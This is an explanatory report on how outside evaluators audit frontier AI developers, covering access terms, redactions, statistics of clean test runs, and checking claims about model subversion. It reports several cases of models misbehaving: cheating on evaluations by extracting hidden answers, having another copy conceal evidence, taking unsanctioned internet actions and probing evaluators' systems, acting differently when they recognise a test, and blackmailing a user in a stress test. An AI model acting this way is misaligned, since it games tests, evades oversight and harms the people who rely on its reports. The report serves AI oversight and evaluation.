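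The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Reuters saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company with such a clause can remove the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place, so it doesn't need the right to approve the full text.

On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, which CNA summarised in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

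Private interviews matter because an employee who thinks the company ignored a biology result is unlikely to say so in front of a manager. Timely publication matters because a report on a model's safeguards is of little use to customers after the company has replaced the model. Disclosing the audit's limits is the easiest of the three for a company to accept, since it reveals only that something is missing. It also lets readers distinguish "we looked at internal use and found nothing" from "we weren't allowed to look at internal use".

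### Anthropic's three tiers

The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

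The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. An auditor could check the biological-weapons claim without knowing the architecture. The exclusion would matter more if a new architecture let a model do much of its reasoning without writing it down, because that could weaken monitoring that relies on written reasoning.

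METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic "cannot veto" them, according to its announcement, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and other limits of its work.

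Only METR has these terms, the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval and dispute redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

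SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so the specialists best placed to check a claim about novices need permission to publish their findings. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. A trial period makes sense for office passes and training data, but it's harder to defend for publication, because a new evaluator with a critical finding would have to ask permission while its future access was under review.

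### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. The company says its four assessors can use some of the internal resources its researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

A team of six at Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a test of the company's monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's training.

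Goodfire will study the inside of models during training. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this sounded a lot like contract work, and it does. The arrangement fits what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation better than it fits an audit.

Apollo has published the most about its terms. It can see relevant OpenAI code and datasets, query mid-training checkpoints, and read the results of reinforcement learning, including the rewards and any available reasoning. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it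 is unfavourable.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo also can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it in an "attestation" or Apollo establishes it independently.

Attestation keeps office rumours out of the report and puts the company on record, where a false statement could have legal consequences. But suppose a researcher tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning. If OpenAI declines to attest to this and Apollo can't find a document that proves it, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The request may also expose the source, since OpenAI knows who is on the approved list, and employees who realise this will probably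 say less.

The redaction terms are better for readers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a cut just because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the agreement.

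| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months |
| Systems | Internal tools roughly equal to those of the risk-assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Code, datasets, training results and checkpoints for agreed claims, models and periods; no internal Slack |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
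| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence; employees' statements need attestation or independent proof; Apollo can explain the effect of both limits |

### Is OpenAI's access "employee-like"?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Many safety researchers think the November programme falls far short, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessments' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack,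 where much everyday discussion takes place.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

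Ahmad's point is partly fair. Many employees at a large company never see unreleased checkpoints or raw training data, so the assessors may see more of these than an ordinary employee does. But ordinary employees can ask a colleague in another team what went wrong last week without first telling management. OpenAI's terms clearly aren't employee-like on staff contact and everyday communication. The lack of industry standards doesn't explain this, because Anthropic had announced much freer contact with staff a month earlier.

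The programme still improves on what OpenAI offered before. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't disclose the redactions on their own authority. Mowshowitz welcomed the new programme and thought OpenAI had picked credible partners, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noticed that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. The Accord is much easier to satisfy because it sets no minimum for access.

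OpenAI has also dismissed three safety employees, who said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Responding publicly to the criticism, OpenAI described the November agreements as a first phase that it intends to build on. Boise State Public Radio's report doesn't include the company's reason for the dismissals, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI fired the three for supporting outside evaluators.

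An auditor who depends on a short list of approved contacts can suddenly lose a valuable one. A contract can reduce this problem by letting the auditor interview former employees and requiring the company to tell the auditor when an approved contact leaves.

### When a redaction removes the evidence

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

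Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3, which would be much less alarming. Publishing the words "roughly two" would probably not have helped a rival, since Anthropic had already published an upper limit of two. The detailed measurements behind the estimate are more sensitive because they could reveal how Anthropic organises its research.

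In this case the public at least found out, because an outsider had read both versions. The episode also shows that an auditor should check both that each published sentence is accurate and that the public version leaves readers with the same impression as the private one.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a good reason to let other researchers see the evidence behind an AI audit as well as the auditor's verdict. A trustworthy auditor's verdict is usually enough for company accounts because accountants have settled methods, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. While experts still disagree about what counts as good evidence, other researchers can find mistakes only if they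 see the evidence.

Evaluators may also soften a report before the company redacts anything, which no redaction clause can prevent. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but went three times, and they got fuller transcripts only on the final visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI then redacted non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to its comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

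Some of METR's practices in other reviews could make the process more open. For its March review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version, judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope, and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. The arrangement for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was weaker. METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. That probably made them more willing to share information, but it let each company decide which of its non-public information the public needed.

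When a company asks to remove a passage, the auditor can ask how much the passage would help a rival or attacker, and how much removing it would change a reader's view of the conclusion. Protecting secrets and informing readers often conflict less than the company fears. If a red team got past a biology filter, the report should leave out the prompt that worked but keep the number of attempts and successes. If the company considers its exact computing budget secret, a rounded figure or a range may be enough. If a manager overruled the biosecurity team, that fact would help an attacker little but matter a great deal to the reader, so the company should need a very good reason to remove it.

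Some evidence is both dangerous to publish and essential to the conclusion, such as a detailed account of how a model helped a novice grow a virus. A second evaluator that has its own specialists and took no part in the original work could read the full version and say publicly whether it reached the same conclusion. Charnock and colleagues' safeguards for sensitive documents would also work here. If the company also refuses this second review, the auditor should state the conclusion with less confidence or leave it out.

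The contract also needs a deadline for redactions. Illinois will require companies to publish a redacted copy of an audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and there is no obvious reason why redacting a voluntary audit report should take longer.

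## Testing the model

Once a company and its auditor have agreed on access, the auditor can start testing the model. A good test has six steps: evaluators state the claim they are testing, choose relevant tasks, draw out the model's full ability, run enough trials, score them, and say how broadly the result applies. In 2026, even experienced evaluators had serious trouble with the last two steps.

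### Ability, tendency and safeguards

The claim that a model gives novices no real help towards a biological weapon is too vague to test. An auditor first has to specify the model version, the novices, their task, and how much improvement would count as real help. The kind of test needed depends on whether the model's filters are on.

Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best, so evaluators usually switch off its safeguards. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested OpenAI's model on hacking challenges that used real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 39% of the hard ones, up from 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

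Tendency tests measure what a model does when it has a choice. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission more often than OpenAI's previous models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people's systems depend on.

Safeguard tests measure whether protections hold when someone tries to get past them. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder. The refusal rate doesn't measure this effect.

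A good result on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A model that refuses nearly every dangerous request may still have dangerous abilities, which matters if someone steals its weights.

### Choosing tasks that bear on the claim

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also gets this rating if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

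Evaluators have often tested hacking with puzzles in which the model looks for a hidden string of characters. Solving these is weak evidence that a model meets either of OpenAI's conditions. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that public puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work its way through. Irregular's challenges on real software are relevant to the first condition, and cyber ranges to the second.

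### Drawing out the model's full ability

A low score can mean the model lacks an ability or that the evaluators failed to bring it out. A tight limit on computing can hide an ability, and the UK AI Security Institute found that raising the usual limits also changed how fast the field appeared to be advancing.

Test results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish *The Last Ones*, a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network. The UK AI Security Institute reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, there is about an even chance that the first two attempts both fail, and evaluators who stopped there might have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

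An audit report should include the number of attempts, the computing budget and other resources used, and whether scores were still rising when the evaluators stopped. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or the evaluators didn't try hard enough to find it.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose evaluators run a test 300 times and the model never fails. A failure might be helping with a forbidden request, or deleting a file it should have kept. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, evaluators look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

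*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model doesn't fail in any of *n* trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30. With 300 trials, the exact limit is 0.99%. The model might never fail in practice, but the test can't rule out a failure rate near 1%, or about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
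|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

One failure in 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate only to about 1.6%. A record with no failures is therefore not much stronger evidence than a record with one, so a company has little reason to hide or explain away a single failure.

The trials have to be independent. If evaluators run each of 30 prompts ten times, and the model nearly always responds to a given prompt in the same way, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 300. The scorers also have to catch every failure. If they miss half, 300 trials with no recorded failures are compatible with a failure rate of about 2%.

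The biggest assumption is that test conditions match real use. Where they don't, the bound applies only to the test, and running another 10,000 trials under the same conditions won't help. This is a particular problem for safeguards because attackers look for requests that work and may share them. A filter can therefore fail far less often on a fixed list of requests than against determined attackers.

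### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without guardrails, and to the model's raw reasoning.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

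| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Estimate beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The lowest estimate is less than a day and a half of working time and the highest is nearly seven weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

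METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but some of the evidence came from the company being tested. METR also acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

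AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July, reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks. The Decoder gives cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. This did no damage but set off a security alert.

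AISI used another AI model to check each run for cheating, and tested this monitor against examples people had identified by hand. The monitor can still miss cases, so the cheating rates are minimums. Staff also read transcripts themselves before AISI publishes capability results. They can't just ask the model whether it cheated, because models didn't reliably acknowledge their cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, so reading it helps only sometimes.

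Auditors should decide how to score cheating before they see the results. Otherwise they could choose the scoring method that suits the client, and with GPT-5.6 Sol that choice would have changed the result more than twentyfold. They should also publish the results under the other methods, as METR did.

### When the model recognises the test or the tester

Even perfect scoring can't help if the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. Evaluators call the ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness." Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a test of whether it would flatter users' political views, told the evaluators it thought they were testing it. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts in which leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

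Models can also pick up clues from the computer they run on. In an experiment that the UK AI Security Institute published in April, an AI agent in an isolated test environment identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

In August 2026 the evaluator Transluce published a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues on whether models also respond to who appears to be asking. The researchers created 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known AI people, 23 of them safety researchers; made-up people with the same employers; celebrities from outside AI; and ordinary Americans. Claude could see each user's email address, name and occupation through a coding tool, much as it might in normal use. It then did four kinds of task that had nothing to do with the user's identity:

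- predicting whether it would stick to its own choice in an ethical dilemma
- estimating its chance of solving hard problems
- grading another answer
- responding to requests that might or might not be harmful

The average differences were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would stick to its choice and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. It also graded 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The made-up employees produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so both the name and the employer seem to matter.

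The effects were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence that it would stick to its choice fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious when the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of AI. Some of the 280 people will stand out by chance, but Askell's 5-point effect was nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users.

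The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Reported confidence fell in 22 of them when she appeared to be asking, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. A full rerun on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 produced similar shifts, but different people had the largest effects, and Askell ranked 45th.

Most of these measures concern what a model predicts about itself or how it marks answers, and the study doesn't show that any model hid a dangerous ability. The shifts were hard to spot, which is more worrying for auditors. In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. Most of the newer models among the 24 mentioned these things much less than older ones did, yet their behaviour still changed.

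Zhong and colleagues point out that many alignment tests use invented names and companies, so they could miss behaviour that only real and important people trigger. Auditors may cause the opposite problem by logging in with work email addresses that show who employs them. An easy precaution is to run part of each test under several ordinary identities and compare the results. If the results differ, the auditor should report each one rather than an average.

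### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The models had to take administrative control of the research division's computers, starting without login details or internet access. AISI says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it planted no route for the models to find and switched off their cyber safeguards.

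Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times and costs, and Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) gives the number of successful runs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

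The same arithmetic gives a lower bound on the success rate when every run succeeds. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%, and eleven in eleven with a rate as low as 76%. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. If AISI had counted that run as a failure, the lower bound would have fallen to about 66%. Either way, both models could clearly do the task, and not by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol's record doesn't prove that it couldn't do the task, because AISI said the model might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up.

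A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine, when they should first have had to break into the company's outward-facing computers. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI called this starting position "assumed compromise". The scores therefore show only what the models can do once someone has broken into a network, not whether they can break in themselves. The mistake probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol apparently started from the same position and still failed. In the next version, AISI plans to test starts from inside and outside the network separately.

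The network also had automated protection software but no security team, human or AI, to detect and respond to an attack. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra more than 15 hours, which might have given real defenders time to find and stop it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautions that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation.

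Other limits could make the results overstate or understate the models' abilities. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' security features, and the network had no real users or cloud services, so it was simpler than most companies' systems. But Haigh thought the network might be better protected than many real ones. AISI also considers the results a minimum, since better software around the models, a bigger budget or human help could improve them.

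AISI says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The models carried out original security research against a hardened network when given only a general goal, which is much of what OpenAI's definition requires. But the definition also requires an attack from beginning to end, and because of the mistake, AISI didn't test the beginning. OpenAI was still right to take the rating seriously, because it had adopted stronger safeguards on the basis that it could not rule out that level of ability.

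The Zero Energy test took five months to build, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. Running the test was cheap by comparison, since even 300 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost only about $50,000. An auditor commissioning a similar test should therefore budget mainly for skilled people to design it and expect to need a harder one soon.

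### Should evaluators sample real use?

If models behave differently in tests, evaluators could study what they do with real users. The best argument for this is that evaluators are bad at imagining how people actually use models. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute studied how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. Only 31% asked directly in ambiguous situations, and people's questions varied far more than machine-generated ones. Whether a model disclosed that it was an AI also depended more on wording and context than on which model it was. A test built on a few invented questions could therefore give badly wrong results.

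Sampling real use can also show how common a problem is, which many tendency tests can't. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had deliberately closed off the model's other options, so the result is almost no evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in normal use. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a paper by AISI researchers that criticised many tests of this kind for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and exaggerating their conclusions. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, wanted researchers to ask how likely the behaviour is and what makes it more likely.

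Defenders of stress tests reply that finding the worst a model might do is useful even if nobody knows how often it would happen. Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic researchers, said his team had openly acknowledged that its scenario didn't represent normal use. Anthropic also warns that the failure rates from its deliberate searches for bad behaviour are rough, and that a finding matters for deployment only if a similar situation could plausibly arise there.

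The main objection to sampling is that it finds problems too late. METR warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public uses them. Anyone waiting for a sample of customers' conversations would have missed the Hugging Face attack.

Making the tests more realistic can be dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two cyber ranges, in 122 runs. The models had no safety filters and could reach the live internet. AISI counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the internet, in a campaign that targeted real people and organisations, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which was safer but less like a real attack.

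Sampling a company's internal use before release is a better compromise because it examines real use earlier. By monitoring internal use, OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the company had noticed and reported such incidents. But if a later model seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and ordinary tests before release couldn't settle whether it had. Internal sampling can still come too late to prevent the first serious incident, and developers' staff don't use a model the way the public does.

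How much an auditor relies on sampling real use should depend on how much harm a failure could do. A company can recover if an AI agent occasionally deletes the wrong file, and a large sample of real use is the best way to measure how often that happens. But if a model helped someone build a biological weapon, a single failure could be catastrophic, and even three million uses without one would be consistent with a failure rate of one in a million. An auditor checking a claim that a model won't give such help should start with capability tests before staff use the model widely, then attack the safeguards before release, and use samples of real conversations mainly to look for near misses.

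## Checking a company's risk claims and reporting the result

Developers make claims that no test of a single model can settle, such as that none of their models has ever worked against them, or that AI has barely sped up their research. An auditor checks such a claim by splitting it into parts that evidence could contradict, then going through the company's records and questioning its staff. Apollo Research has published a useful breakdown of one such claim, and METR has done most of the completed work.

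### Splitting a broad claim into parts

"Our models are under control" is too vague to check. Apollo narrows it to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the measures that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Apollo Research argues that developers must be able to make four claims with confidence:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
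3. No model ever attempted it during internal use.
4. The company would detect a model's reasoning about it.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues had already sketched this approach in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). They described how a developer could argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. One possible argument was that the model can't scheme. Apollo's four claims don't include it, which makes sense because Apollo showed in 2024 that frontier models could scheme in controlled settings.

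The claims depend on one another. If nobody would have noticed an attempt at subversion during internal use, a clean record is weak evidence. Clean test results are also weak evidence if the model recognised the tests. If training accidentally rewarded subversion, the auditor has reason to doubt all the other clean results.

OpenAI has adopted the four claims for Apollo's assessment but words two of them differently. In the version that Mowshowitz quotes, strong tests "do not elicit subversion" and the reasoning behind subversion "would be detectable". Both wordings are easier to defend, because a test can fail to elicit subversion if it is a poor test, and reasoning can be detectable without anyone at the company reading it. Apollo's announcement of the project also uses "detectable", so Apollo seems to have accepted that change. Auditors should settle such wording before they start, because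 the company will later quote the conclusion in the agreed terms.

### Finding evidence for each part

OpenAI has promised Apollo Research training data, checkpoints and records of training interventions. Apollo has a particular reason to look closely at rewards. It has described earlier joint work in which models, as reinforcement learning went on, could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over users' instructions, and even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. This shows that training can encourage behaviour nobody intended, though it is not an example of subversion. A policy against rewarding bad behaviour is therefore weak evidence that none was rewarded. The auditor should pull out high-scoring episodes and check how the model earned the score.

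The claim about testing depends on the assumption that the tests would have found a bad tendency if the model had one. Anthropic relied on this assumption when it concluded that Claude Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would make it riskier. According to a critique published by Redwood Research, current evidence doesn't strongly support the assumption. Auditors can check it by deliberately training bad tendencies into similar models and seeing whether the tests catch them. If the tests catch nine out of ten, the auditor can estimate a 90% detection rate, though planted tendencies may be easier to find than ones that developed unnoticed.

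Reading a random sample of records isn't enough to audit a company's internal use of a model. If staff ran a million sessions and the model attempted subversion in five of them, an auditor who read 10,000 sessions at random would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of the attempts. The auditor needs software that searches all the records. The auditor can also add fake attempts to the records to measure how many the software misses.

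If the software finds 80% of the fake attempts, a single real attempt would have a 20% chance of being missed. Five real attempts would have about a 0.03% chance of all being missed, provided the misses are independent. The auditor could therefore rule out a pattern of attempts with much more confidence than a single attempt, but even one attempt would make a claim that no model "ever" attempted subversion false.

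Detection depends largely on whether models write their reasoning down. METR investigated this at four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*. It concluded from information about the models' architecture that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. METR also tested models on four benchmarks without written reasoning and ran experiments on how misleading written reasoning can be. It relied on the companies' statements that they hadn't deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable. This matters because a model trained that way might write a tidy account that has little to do with why it acts.

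### The dispute over Apollo's scope

By early December 2026 Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much of this evidence Apollo would see. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI took the whole assessment to cover one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, plus transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders can't tell who is right.

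If Meinke is right, Apollo could report whether that part of training encouraged subversion, but it would have no basis for concluding that no model had attempted subversion during internal use. The research group Nightingale thinks Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

An auditor that can't tell whether a company's risk claim is true can legitimately say so, though this would be awkward for everyone. That result is more useful than a confident answer to an easier question. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

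### Interviews, records and what is missing

Employees are good at telling an auditor where to look, but they are less reliable on quantities. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", Boise State Public Radio reported.

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Benchmark records suggested a roughly twofold speed-up.

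Both numbers could be correct. If AI made half of a job 12 times faster and didn't change the other half, the whole job would be only about 1.8 times faster.

The same study shows why auditors should ask what a company's figures leave out. Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got 1.9, mainly because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. An auditor who checked only Anthropic's arithmetic might have found nothing wrong. Auditors would find a gap like this by comparing the models behind each published figure with a list of every model the company has trained.

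Some employees may be afraid to talk. Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Even if the investigation had nothing to do with their dismissal, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders. Auditors can reduce the risk to employees by using an interview to learn which document to request and then citing that document instead of the interview, provided they request enough others that the request doesn't reveal who they spoke to.

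### METR's work so far

METR has produced the four main precedents, with help from a Redwood Research contractor on the Hugging Face break-in.

| Work | Dates | What METR could see |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | From October 2025 to November 2026 | For the sabotage reviews, the unredacted report, Anthropic's internal critique and answers to questions; interviews with key staff for the first one |
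| *Frontier Risk Report* | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | The most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with their raw reasoning; non-public information about use, monitoring and the pace of progress |
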